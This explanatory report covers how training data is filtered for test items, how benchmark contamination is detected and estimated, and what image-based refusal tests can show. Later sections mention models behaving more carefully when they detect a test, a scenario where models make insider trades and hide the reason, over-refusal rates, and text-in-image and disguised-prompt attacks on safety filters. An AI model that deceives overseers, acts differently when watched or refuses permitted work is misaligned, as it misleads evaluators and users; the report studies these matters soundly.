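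The rule for shared images is easier to dispute, because a training example with a different question can still contain the test answer, for instance if its text lists the sales figure for every country. This appears to be the recurring problem that DatologyAI's team calls "fact-dump contamination", and the team lowers the text threshold for the benchmarks affected. It also lowers the threshold where fixed instructions make up much of a test item's text. The team chose these thresholds by trying values from 0.4 to 1.0 and having a language model judge a sample of the flagged pairs.

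Some benchmarks have too little text to compare, such as RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a short phrase. For these benchmarks, the program uses the image alone, with a threshold of at least 0.995.

### Removing by image alone

Many developers compare only images when they search their training data for test items, whatever the test. Wang and colleagues removed images used in more than 90 tasks from their 100-billion-pair corpus and do not describe comparing text. This suits the encoders they trained, because the answer to an ImageNet item is just a category name such as "goldfish", which is not distinctive enough to search for.

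For models that answer questions, image-only removal is safer than a joint rule in one respect, because it also discards captions and fact lists that contain the answer, but it removes more training data. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a filter based on perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when a picture is resized or compressed. The filter removed any training image whose 64-bit code differed from a test image's by at most five bits. This removed 5,741 images and, because most of them came with several questions, 35,649 training examples, some of which were probably harmless.

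Image-only removal also leaves behind text that appears without its image. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped every training example with an image whose perceptual hash matched one in a multimodal test. It then searched the corpus for CharXiv items with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs still there. DatologyAI's joint rule would have missed these too, because a page without the chart never reaches the text check. Removing them requires a separate search of all text. Anthropic still reported a CharXiv score, after a test with altered questions indicated that memorization had probably added little, but it withheld the MMMU-Pro score.

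Wiedmann and colleagues compared the images in FineVision with those in 66 test sets and flagged any with a similarity of 0.95 or more. They left the flagged images in the released corpus because a similar image doesn't prove that an example is contaminated. Developers who train on FineVision therefore have to do any removal themselves.

### False matches and missed copies

Relying on similarity alone can produce false matches. Xu examined by hand all 20 medical images that a strict check had flagged. The images and their matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one possible exception. *ReVA* (2026) compared 558,128 training images with two common collections of ordinary photographs, found that the flagged pairs were also false matches, and kept every image.

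A looser similarity threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false positives. *ViCLIP-OT* and *FineVision* used the same copy-detection model, but *ViCLIP-OT* set the threshold at 0.8 and *FineVision* set it at 0.95. Neither threshold can be right for photographs, scans and charts alike, which is a good reason to set one separately for each benchmark.

Another option is to use similarity only to find candidate matches, then check each one. *MoLE* (2026) first looks for exact copies, then retrieves the 20 most similar test images for each view of a training image. It discards the training example only if it can line up matching points in the two pictures and the overlapping areas also look alike. The overlap may be a small part of one picture, so this method can catch a test diagram that also appears on a scanned textbook page, where the hash of the whole page would not match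 the hash of the diagram.

Text filters can wrongly flag training examples that share only stock phrases with a test item. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) describes a search for matching runs of 13 words that treats any run found in more than 20 training examples as a template. The search normally flags an example that contains at least half of a test item's runs, but the threshold rises to 90% when template runs are included in the count. It skips questions shorter than 50 characters, so a question like "How many bars are shown?" can be caught only by an exact match or the image check.

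### What filters miss

DatologyAI's filter covered only the image-and-text data its team trained on. *20/20 Vision Language Models* acknowledges that the ready-made language backbone may have memorized test items in its own pre-training. The vision encoder may have done so too. The comparison between curated and uncurated data is still fair, since both sets of models started with the same backbone and encoder, but the scores could be too high.

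Paraphrases and translations also get through. "Count the countries that sold more electric cars than Norway" shares no run of four words with the original question, and a Spanish translation wouldn't either. Such rewording is routine in current training data. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the phrasing of questions to give models more variety, and DatologyAI's starting corpus includes answers that other models had rewritten. In *K2-Horizon*, about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches removed were near-exact copies. This may be because most leaks are word for word, or only because a search for runs of eight words finds little else.

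A filter can remove only the tests that its operator knew about and chose to include. A filter run in June could not have searched for a benchmark released in September, even if the benchmark's images were already in the corpus. K2-Horizon's developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. They left any matches for the other 190 in the training data, so anyone who runs one of those benchmarks may be testing the model on items it was trained on.

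Benchmark makers put unique codes called canary strings in test files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the code from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Their developers evidently did not exclude every page that contains it. The code also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so reproducing it doesn't prove that the models were trained on the test items. The method is weaker still for image tests, because a picture copied to another site no longer has the code with it.

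### What developers report

Open projects describe their filters in the most detail.

| Source | What has to match | Image rule | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | Image and text, with exceptions | Similarity of at least 0.95 | 0.19% of documents |
| *VisionPsy-Nano* | Image | At most 5 of 64 bits differ | 35,649 examples |
| *M3OPD-Reasoner* | Separate rules for text, images and video | At most 4 of 64 bits differ, then a second check | 1,227 examples |
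| *MoLE* | Image | Exact copy, or matching points and pixels | Not stated |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Image | Similarity of at least 0.95 | None, flagged only |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Image, in addition to its text methods | Matching perceptual hash | Not stated |

Anthropic's later system cards, for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), mention deduplication and classification of the training data but do not describe any removal of test images. Anthropic may still remove them, since even the Mythos Preview card referred readers to an older document for the full method. Anthropic has also moved to newer image tests, which makes it less likely that test items are in the training data but does not rule it out. BenchCAD, one of the four image tests in the Opus 5 card, came out in May 2026, the same month as the model's reported cutoff.

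The European summaries for GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 family also do not establish whether these models were trained on a benchmark, so outsiders have to look for evidence in the models' answers.

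## How contamination is detected and how far it raises scores

When a test has leaked into a model's training data, the model works out some of its answers and recalls others. Let p be the share of items it has memorized, a its accuracy on items it has not seen, and m its accuracy on the memorized ones. Then

observed score = (1 − p)a + pm

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model has memorized 200 of them. If it answers 50% of the unseen questions and 95% of the memorized ones correctly, it gets 400 + 190 = 590 right and scores 59% instead of 50%. The leak adds p(m − a) to the score, where p is the share of questions memorized, m is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a is its accuracy on unseen ones. In this example, that is 0.2 × 45, or 9 points.

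The same leak adds less to a strong model's score. If a were 80%, the score would rise by only 3 points, to 83%. Leaks can reverse a ranking, since a clean model with a true accuracy of 55% would rank below the contaminated model that scores 59%. However, strong models may have a higher p. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which even limited leakage raised scores, especially those of larger models, presumably because they memorize more of what they see.

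The formula gives only a rough estimate. A model may not retain a question that appeared once in its training data, so p can be much smaller than the share of test items that appeared there. The formula also assumes the memorized items are of average difficulty. If they are mostly easy items that the model would have answered correctly anyway, the leak raises the score by less than p(m − a).

The observed score alone can't determine p, a and m, so detection methods compare it with a second measurement, taken where memorized answers help less or where memorization leaves some other trace.

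### Leaving out the image

The simplest check is to ask the questions without their images. A model that can say how many bars are taller than Norway's without seeing the chart is either guessing or remembering. The researchers who published the MMStar benchmark in 2024 measured leakage this way:

leakage = score of the multimodal model without images − score of its language backbone

Subtracting the backbone's score accounts for questions that a language model can answer from general knowledge. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) cites the MMStar work's finding that Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, a test of university-level subjects, while its backbone scored 17.9%. The 25.7-point gap suggests that the multimodal model's training data included MMMU questions. The gap may overstate the leak, though. Random guessing scores above 20% on MMMU,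 so the backbone probably often failed to answer in the expected form.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tried this check on models they had deliberately trained on test items. Without images, the older open model, LLaVA-v1.5, scored 19.39% on MMStar questions before this training and 30.51% after three passes over the test with LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, it scored only 8.69% without images, although its score with images had risen by 13 points. The check would not have flagged that model, perhaps because the model had learned to associate the answers with the images.

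### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized items that appeared after all its training data, so p is zero for them and the score equals a. If older items are equally difficult, the score on them is inflated by p(m − a), the difference between the old-item and new-item scores.

Roberts and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with text models, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, two websites that regularly post new programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4 did worse on problems published after its cutoff. Among the older problems, it was more likely to solve those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. This correlation is better evidence of memorization than the drop alone, because newer problems might be harder.

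With images, a drop in score after the cutoff may only mean that the later pictures show products or people the model could not have learned about, so charts and geometry diagrams suit the method better. Running the same items on an older model shows whether the later ones are simply harder, as it does when measuring cutoffs.

### The order of the questions

A model trained on a benchmark's file may have learned the order of the questions as well as the answers. To test for this, a researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to thousands of shuffled orders. If almost no shuffled order is as probable as the published one, the model was probably trained on the file.

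Xu ran this test on medical image benchmarks with 10,000 shuffles. For Qwen2.5-VL on the SLAKE benchmark, the p-value was 0.0005, meaning about one shuffle in 2,000 did as well as the published order. Two older models without medical training showed no such effect. But on another benchmark, PathVQA, the published order had as strong an advantage for one of those older models as for a suspect model. PathVQA groups its questions by microscope slide, so neighbouring questions help predict each other even for a model that has never seen the file.

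Without the older models for comparison, Xu would have reported a false leak. Two other detectors in the study, which looked for items that a model predicted unusually well, failed because they flagged one of the older models about as strongly as the models suspected of contamination.

The order test can also miss real leaks. Park and colleagues found that it gave no useful signal on models they had deliberately contaminated. After LLaVA had trained for three passes on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the test's p-value was 0.935 with LoRA and 0.932 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning programs usually shuffle their examples, so there was probably no fixed order to learn.

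### Changing the task

Liu and Zhang give the model four tasks on the same picture: answering the benchmark's question, writing a caption, proposing a question of its own, and judging whether a given answer is correct. A second model grades the captions and proposed questions. Liu and Zhang expect a model that has memorized answers to do much better on the original questions than on the other tasks.

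Training directly on a test can inflate a model's score by more than 30 percentage points. In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-VL on the test questions and answers of RealWorldQA raised accuracy on those questions from 58.82% to 96.21% for the model with 3 billion parameters and from 63.27% to 96.21% for the one with 7 billion.

The other tasks gave a much weaker signal. The smaller model's caption score fell from 88.50% to 85.16% and its score for proposing questions from 70.78% to 63.40%. The larger model's caption score and its accuracy in judging answers each fell by less than a point. Answering questions had been the larger model's weakest task, so the leak made its scores more similar across tasks, reducing their standard deviation from 13.31 to 10.28 points.

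Clean models can also have uneven scores. On MME, a general test of image understanding, Qwen2-VL answered 88.25% of questions correctly but scored only 59.58% when judging answers. Liu and Zhang suggest that memorization may explain such gaps, but the model may have had less practice at judging answers. Uneven scores are a reason to investigate further, but they are weak evidence of contamination without a clean version of the same model for comparison.

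### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues test for contamination by keeping a question and changing its picture. In one item, the picture shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35, and the model must choose the limit from 25, 35 and 45. They generated a similar picture in which the sign reads 45. The correct answer is then 45, but a model that has memorized the original item is likely to answer 35.

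To make each new item, they picked one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer. Given the original picture, the question, and both answers, GPT-4o then wrote a detailed description of a picture that would make the new answer right. An edge-detection program traced the outlines of the original picture. The image generator Flux drew a new picture from the description, and an add-on called ControlNet made it follow the outlines to keep the original layout. Finally, people discarded every picture for which the question no longer had one clear answer.

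Many more pictures were unusable when GPT-4o received only the question and the new answer in the description step, without the old answer. Some lacked something the question asked about.

Park and colleagues contaminated LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on the test items for one, two or three passes. They trained separate versions on MMStar and RealWorldQA, and used both LoRA and several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy with LoRA.

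| Passes over the test | MMStar, original | MMStar, changed | RealWorldQA, original | RealWorldQA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 37.78% | 69.29% | 52.05% | 56.36% |
| One | 52.53% | 44.24% | 62.73% | 51.36% |
| Two | 50.71% | 37.58% | 70.00% | 52.73% |
| Three | 54.34% | 38.18% | 79.55% | 44.77% |

The clean model scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, while every contaminated version scored lower. Park and colleagues therefore flag any model whose score falls when the pictures change, which requires no clean model for comparison. The rule also worked for Qwen2-VL. The clean version scored 70.45% on the original RealWorldQA items and 71.36% on the changed ones. After contamination through three passes of LoRA training, it scored 88.86% on the originals and 61.59% on the changed items.

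The formula suggests that the contaminated models did more than repeat memorized answers. If m is 100%, LLaVA must have memorized about 57% of the RealWorldQA items to rise from 52.05% to 79.55%. If it had repeated all those answers on the changed pictures, it would have got them wrong and scored about 24%. It scored 44.77%, so it probably used the new pictures to answer many of the items it had memorized. Some of the original gain may also have come from practice with this kind of question.

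Two other experiments support this result. Three passes of LoRA training on reworded questions, which a word-matching filter would miss, still raised LLaVA's score on the original RealWorldQA to 59.09%. It scored only 38.86% on the changed items, so the method detected this leak too. The second experiment replaced the generated pictures with NaturalBench, which has pairs of real photographs that give the same question different answers. A clean LLaVA scored about 66% on each half of NaturalBench. After three passes of LoRA training on one half, it scored 91.11% on that half and 57.32% on the other.

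### Limits of the changed images

The changed MMStar items are much easier than the originals, as the clean model's gain of 31.5 points shows. The generator often makes the relevant object larger and clearer, such as a sign that was barely legible in the original photograph. This protects clean models from false accusations but allows some contaminated models to pass. Suppose a model gets every memorized item right on the original test and wrong on the changed one, and otherwise performs like clean LLaVA. Its two scores would be equal when

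37.78 + 62.22p = 69.29(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 24%. On MMStar, a model could therefore have memorized almost a quarter of the items without being flagged. On RealWorldQA, where the clean model gains only 4.3 points, the same calculation gives about 4%. A tester who has a clean version of the model can do better by comparing the two models' changes in score.

Park and colleagues also lost many items in the editing, keeping 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 and 495 of MMStar's 1,500. (They also give the MMStar figure as 478, but the published percentages fit 495.) The remaining items seem slightly easier than the full tests, since clean LLaVA scored 37.78% on the MMStar items they kept and 32.87% on all 1,500. The generator rendered lettering and complex shapes poorly, so the method is likely to exclude many charts and documents. It works only when the answer depends on the picture.

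Park and colleagues introduced all the contamination through fine-tuning, because training a model from the start would have cost too much. To approximate a leak in pre-training, they mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples and made one pass through them. The model scored 51.82% on the original items, no better than the clean model, and 50.00% on the changed ones. Their rule flags the model as contaminated, but the two scores differ by only eight questions. The experiment shows that training on a test doesn't always raise a model's score measurably, but it leaves open what happens when the same item appears on dozens of web pages among billions of image-text pairs.

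Park and colleagues also tested models they had not contaminated on the changed RealWorldQA items. GPT-4o improved by 4.25 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 3.22 and InternVL2.5 by 0.72. These results are consistent with clean models but can't rule out a small leak, especially in InternVL2.5, whose score hardly changed.

### Leaked tests in text base models

A base model is a language model that has finished pre-training but has had no post-training. Testers usually give it several solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. If nothing stops it after the answer, it may write more questions in the same format.

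Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some of these extra questions were real test items. They gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. The model solved it, then wrote out the next four problems in the test's order, with their official solutions, though none of the four had been in its input. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original file.

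The November 2026 study covered four base models and 20 text benchmarks. Qin and colleagues let each model write until it reached a length limit and compared the output with the rest of the test. They counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options or passage, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capital letters and spacing. They then rescored each model's ordinary test results, counting every leaked item as wrong.

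| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

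OpenBookQA tests elementary science, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. ERNIE had the highest average before the correction and the lowest after it.

Reproducing a test item word for word is stronger evidence of contamination than a fall in score, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long question, its options and a misspelled word by chance. Short or paired items are less conclusive. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one can often guess the other. For all four models, 13% to 14% of it was flagged as leaked. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage but still score them as zero, which accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's small fall in score.

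Leaks can also enter during post-training. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier study of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks and grades them with hidden checks. In nine of 63 tasks, the model stated rules while working that appeared in the hidden checks but not in its instructions. The older Kimi K3 did this in one. Some of these rules might be good guesses. For example, the model listed the four vocal ranges used to grade a piece of choral music, but such ranges are in many textbooks. The difference between the two models is harder to explain as guessing. Before this study, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) had already given training leakage and flawed tests as reasons for dropping that widely used coding benchmark.

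### Why exact matching misses leaks

HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but tests the code more thoroughly. ERNIE wrote out the question for 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because its solutions rarely matched the HumanEval+ reference solutions word for word. Reference solutions can differ between versions of a dataset, and ERNIE had apparently learned the ones from the original HumanEval. When leaked items were scored as zero, it therefore scored 3.66 on HumanEval and 78.66 on HumanEval+.

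If Qin and colleagues had counted every item whose question matched, ERNIE's corrected average would have been 60.93 instead of 68.55. Even this looser rule misses paraphrases and translations. The models' output was also capped, at 256 tokens for MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, which is enough for only a few questions. A model may also have memorized an item without writing it out in this setting. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no matches doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean.

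### Why scoring leaked items as zero over-corrects

Scoring every leaked item as zero underestimates a model's true accuracy, because the model might have answered some of those items correctly without memorizing them. If p is the share of items that leaked and a is the true accuracy, the corrected score is (1 − p)a. With p at 80% and a at 90%, that is 18%.

OpenBookQA shows how large this error can be. ERNIE's score fell from 98.60% to 14.20% when leaked items were counted as wrong. But only 73 of the 500 items had not leaked, and judging by the published figures, ERNIE got 71 of those right (97%). DeepSeek, with no detected leaks on this test, scored 95.80%. The questions are evidently easy for models of this size, so the leak probably added very little.

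GPQA is more informative because its questions are hard. By the same arithmetic, ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked items correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). Its reported score was 59.15%, so the leak seems to have added about 9 points. Scoring the leaked items as zero instead lowers the score by 26 points. ERNIE's 50% on the items without a detected leak is about the same as the 50.89% that DeepSeek and MiMo each scored on the whole test, so its lead on GPQA may come entirely from the leak.

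A fairer correction is to leave leaked items out of the score. Across all 20 benchmarks, this would give ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four. That figure is probably too high, because the remaining items include leaks that exact matching missed, as on HumanEval+. It also relies on very few items in some tests, with only six left in HumanEval. ERNIE's true average is therefore likely to be between 68.55 and 84. The study can't determine whether ERNIE should rank first or last, but it does show that 85.17 is not a reliable measure of the model's performance on new questions.

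### Multimodal models with a contaminated backbone

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the model as "a clean research baseline" and invites developers to train it further. "Clean" here means that the weights come straight from pre-training. If a developer connected a vision encoder to this backbone, GSM8K or GPQA scores would be unreliable for the resulting multimodal model too, even if the new image-text pairs contained no test items.

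The effect on image tests is less certain because Qin and colleagues tested only text benchmarks. If a backbone had memorized the text of an image test, such as the CharXiv questions and answers in Anthropic's corpus, its score would rise mainly on questions with distinctive wording.

MMStar's measure would miss answers that the backbone has memorized, because they raise both the backbone's score and the multimodal model's score without images, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. A tester should therefore also compare the multimodal model's score without images with random guessing and with the scores of other language models. Changing the picture so that the correct answer changes should still reveal memorization, whichever part of the model learned the original answer.

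When the backbone's weights are public, a tester can also check for contamination directly by giving the backbone a few questions and answers from an image benchmark, without the pictures, and seeing whether it writes the next ones. This is much harder with finished commercial models, because post-training teaches them to stop after answering and developers rarely release the base version.

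## What refusal tests on images can show

A refusal test for a multimodal model pairs each request with an image. The harm can come from the words, from the picture, or only from the two together, so a tester needs to know why a model declined as well as how often.

### How the tests work

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a bottle of bleach next to a bottle of acidic toilet cleaner and asks, "Can I pour these into the same bucket?" The question and both products are ordinary, but mixing the products releases a poisonous gas. To answer safely, the model has to read the labels, connect them with the question and warn the user. If the second bottle held plain water, the same warning would be a mistake.

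*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests models on 1,181 scenarios that each combine an image with a request. The correct response to each scenario is to answer, answer with caution, warn, or refuse. The test also includes 2,452 altered versions, many of which remove the danger, as the water does in the example. The model first responds as it would to an ordinary user. In a separate request, it reports what in the text and the image matters for safety. It then responds to the altered versions. GPT-5.4 grades all of this against a reference description, without seeing the image. In a check of 200 records, its grades for the ordinary responses agreed with human grades 92.5% of the time.

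Most refusal tests measure less than Li and Liu's, which also tracks over-refusal. VLSBench, from 2024, counts the share of responses that refuse or warn. In Li and Liu's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ordinary answer to only 20.7% of the scenarios that called for a warning or refusal, the lowest share among eleven models. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision did so for 61.1%. But GPT-5.4 classed 29.6% of all Claude's results as over-refusal, which a count like VLSBench's would not reveal.

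A model that handles both harmful and harmless requests well on a test may still be unsafe in use. Its developer may have trained it on the test, so that it warns about the chemicals in a test photograph but not about the same chemicals in other bottles. It may not recognize what an image shows, and give a harmless answer only because it lacks the information to give a harmful one. Or it may detect that it is being tested and respond more carefully than it would to a real user.

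### Rewriting published safety tests

*SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewrites test items to make training on them less useful. (This is a different team from the one that trained encoders on 100 billion pairs.) The program can change the text in ways such as paraphrasing it, replacing up to five words with synonyms, adding typing errors or mixing several languages. It can also flip or recolour the image, insert an object, or have an image generator draw a new picture from a description of the old one. Other changes move content between text and image. One of these, called FigStep after an earlier attack on multimodal models, replaces the typed request with an image of its text. GPT-4o checks that generated pictures keep the meaning of the originals.

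The main experiment uses MLLMGuard, a safety test in English and Chinese that covers privacy, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and legality. Its attack success degree measures how harmful the responses are, so lower is safer. Its perfect answer rate is the share of responses that are both safe and responsible.

Wang and colleagues first tried the changes one at a time. These are some of the results for the open model InternVL-Chat-V1.5:

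| Change to the test | Attack success degree | Perfect answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 40.2% |
| Add "answer step by step" | 32.7 | 31.0% |
| Flip, pad or recolour the image | 34.0 | 36.5% |
| Draw a new image from a description | 34.9 | 26.1% |
| Paraphrase the text | 36.7 | 26.1% |
| Replace up to five words | 38.7 | 26.9% |
| Insert an object into the image | 39.4 | 26.5% |
| Show the request as lettering | 42.0 | 17.1% |

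They then chose word replacement and lettering, which they considered the most influential changes, and tested 17 models. All 17 did worse on both measures:

| Model | Attack success degree, original | Attack success degree, changed | Perfect answer rate, original | Perfect answer rate, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.49 | 25.42 | 56.37% | 51.89% |
| o3 | 32.66 | 35.08 | 43.40% | 30.24% |
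| InternVL-3-78B | 30.04 | 39.34 | 39.04% | 21.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.46 | 40.17 | 44.04% | 33.96% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 32.41 | 42.17 | 40.19% | 29.30% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 37.53 | 44.31 | 22.69% | 11.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.96 | 43.14 | 20.23% | 16.27% |

Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models had memorized which answers are safe, and that test items had leaked into their training data.

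### Memorized answers or harder questions

The release dates make that reading less likely. The MLLMGuard paper appeared in June 2024, after LLaVA-1.5 (October 2023), DeepSeek-VL (March 2024) and InternVL-Chat-V1.5 (April 2024), so none of these three models can have trained on the published test. Some of the test's pictures came from social media and may have been in their training data, but without the test's requests. All three models still did worse on the changed items, with their attack success degree rising by 3.2 to 9.8 points. Among the newer models, InternVL-3-78B's rise of 9.3 points is within that range, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rise of 10.7 points is slightly above it.

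A simpler explanation is that the changed items are harder. Wang and colleagues applied the same two changes to MMBench and MM-Vet, which test general ability, and every model's accuracy fell there too, by about 1 to 7 points. Putting text in an image is also a known way to get past a model's safety training, because that training covers typed requests much better than words in a picture. A test that uses this method measures resistance to an attack as well as memory.

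The results for single changes support the same conclusion. Adding "answer step by step" lowered the perfect answer rate by 9 points, even though it left the original item intact and a model that had memorized the item should still have recognized it. A full paraphrase changes more of the wording than replacing a few words with synonyms, but it raised the attack success degree less. Perhaps the synonyms replaced the words that triggered refusals. Reacting to particular words is a safety problem, but a model can do this without having seen the test.

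The average also mixes refusal with accuracy. On the changed test, InternVL-Chat-V1.5 had an attack success degree of 82 for truthfulness and an average of 32 for the other four categories. Since its overall score on the original test was also 32, much of its apparent loss of safety may be a loss of accuracy.

The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a model's refusals depend on how a request looks, whether or not the model trained on the test. It is less clear how much an average rewording affects refusals, because the main results use two of the strongest changes.

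To isolate memorization, a tester could rewrite the items without changing their difficulty, then compare the model's drop in score with the drop for models older than the test, as with capability tests.

### New prompts and public ones

Writing entirely new requests avoids the need to rewrite old ones, but the new requests may not resemble the old ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten text filters on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Each filter is a separate model that labels a user's prompt safe or unsafe before the main model responds. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap was much smaller for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which classified 56.2% of the public prompts and 49.7% of the new ones correctly.

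The public and new prompts are different kinds of request. A typical public prompt openly asks for a program that hijacks people's computers. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Nothing in the wording is harmful, and an honest clerk might ask the same thing. A filter could miss this prompt even if it had not memorized any others. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

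The sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public ones and only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets most prompts through will therefore score higher on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 51.1% on public prompts and 24.8% on new ones, but the published figures imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Nearly all of the gap comes from the public set's larger share of harmless prompts, which the filter labelled correctly, so the lower score on new prompts is not strong evidence of a failure to generalize.

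Qwen3Guard's gap remains after the same correction. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones. It is harder to say whether this comes from training on the public prompts or from their plainer wording. Across all ten filters, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test with mostly explicit requests. It was 57% on jailbreaks that researchers collected from real users in 2022 and 2023, although these had been public for years, and 97% on new prompts written in business language. Being public clearly doesn't make a prompt easy to catch, and explicit requests seem much easier to catch than disguised ones. Young states that the study cannot prove contamination.

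*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites work on similar filters in which scores were up to 8.4 points too high when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. These scores measure the chance that a filter rates a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, so they aren't directly comparable with accuracy. Still, the 8.4-point figure suggests that familiarity with the datasets is unlikely to account for most of a 57-point gap.

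All these filters read only text. An image filter could fail in the same way if its developer trained it on pictures of obvious weapons and a user then sent a photograph of an innocent-looking component.

### When a published prompt makes failure more likely

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a small text-only study by Aithos, reports that a leaked safety prompt can lower a model's score, although a leak is usually expected to raise it because the model has learned to refuse the prompt. The study uses a scenario published in November 2023 in which a model can trade shares on inside information. In the original research, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, half of them close to the original in length and half much shorter or longer, and ran each one 100 times on every model.

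Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, rarely with much longer versions, and almost never with much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Aithos suggests that exposure to the prompt in training made Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 more likely to fail on it.

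A leak of safety test items into the training data could make a model look less safe than it is. Web pages about a safety test often describe how a model misbehaved in it, and a model trained on those pages learns the bad response along with the prompt. In the mixture formula for leaked items, accuracy on memorized items would then be lower than on unseen ones.

But the evidence for exposure is weak. Failures also peaked near the published prompt in older models, such as Claude Haiku 3, whose training data Aithos believes ended before the prompt appeared. Selection could produce the same pattern, because researchers publish a prompt when it gets models to misbehave, and most rewordings of it will probably work less well. Qwen 3 also failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the exact original, which suggests that length and structure matter more than memory of the wording.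 With one scenario and no control over what the models trained on, the study can't separate these explanations. It does show that the result for one published wording can be far from a model's usual behaviour, in this case overstating how often it fails.

### Passing without recognizing the image

A model can't give specific help with an object it doesn't recognize. Suppose a user photographs a new type of lock and asks how to open it without a key. A model that recognizes the lock might describe its weak point. A model whose image-text pairs predate the lock may suggest calling a locksmith, and a refusal test would count that as a safe response. If the user then types the lock's name, the same model may explain the weak point, because its language backbone was trained on newer text. The safe score would then reflect the age of the image data rather than a tendency to refuse.

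Failing to recognize an image can also lower a model's safety score when the safe response is a warning. If a violent group's new symbol is missing from the training data, the model may treat it as decoration and write a cheerful slogan to go with it. Whether the test counts this as a failure depends on the grader. A grader with a reference description will catch it, but a grader model with the same training cutoff, given only the picture and the slogan, may also fail to recognize the symbol.

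How much the age of the training data matters therefore depends on what the test images show. Many hazards look much as they did ten years ago. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs that inspectors took at more than 50 Chinese building sites between July and November 2025. In the multiple-choice part, the model picks the hazard from four similar options. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended in July 2025, chose correctly on 46.4% of July's pictures, 54.6% of October's and 47.3% of November's. Kimi K2.5 scored 45.6% on July's pictures, 53.9% on September's and 49.8% on November's.

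These scores show no steady decline, and Cui and colleagues don't claim one. Most models' scores varied by 8 to 13 points from month to month, probably because the sites, the weather and the stage of the work changed. October's figure rests on only 66 questions. An unguarded scaffold edge in November looks much like one in July, so a cutoff should matter little here. A cutoff would probably matter more for new symbols and products, as it does for accuracy on pictures of new things.

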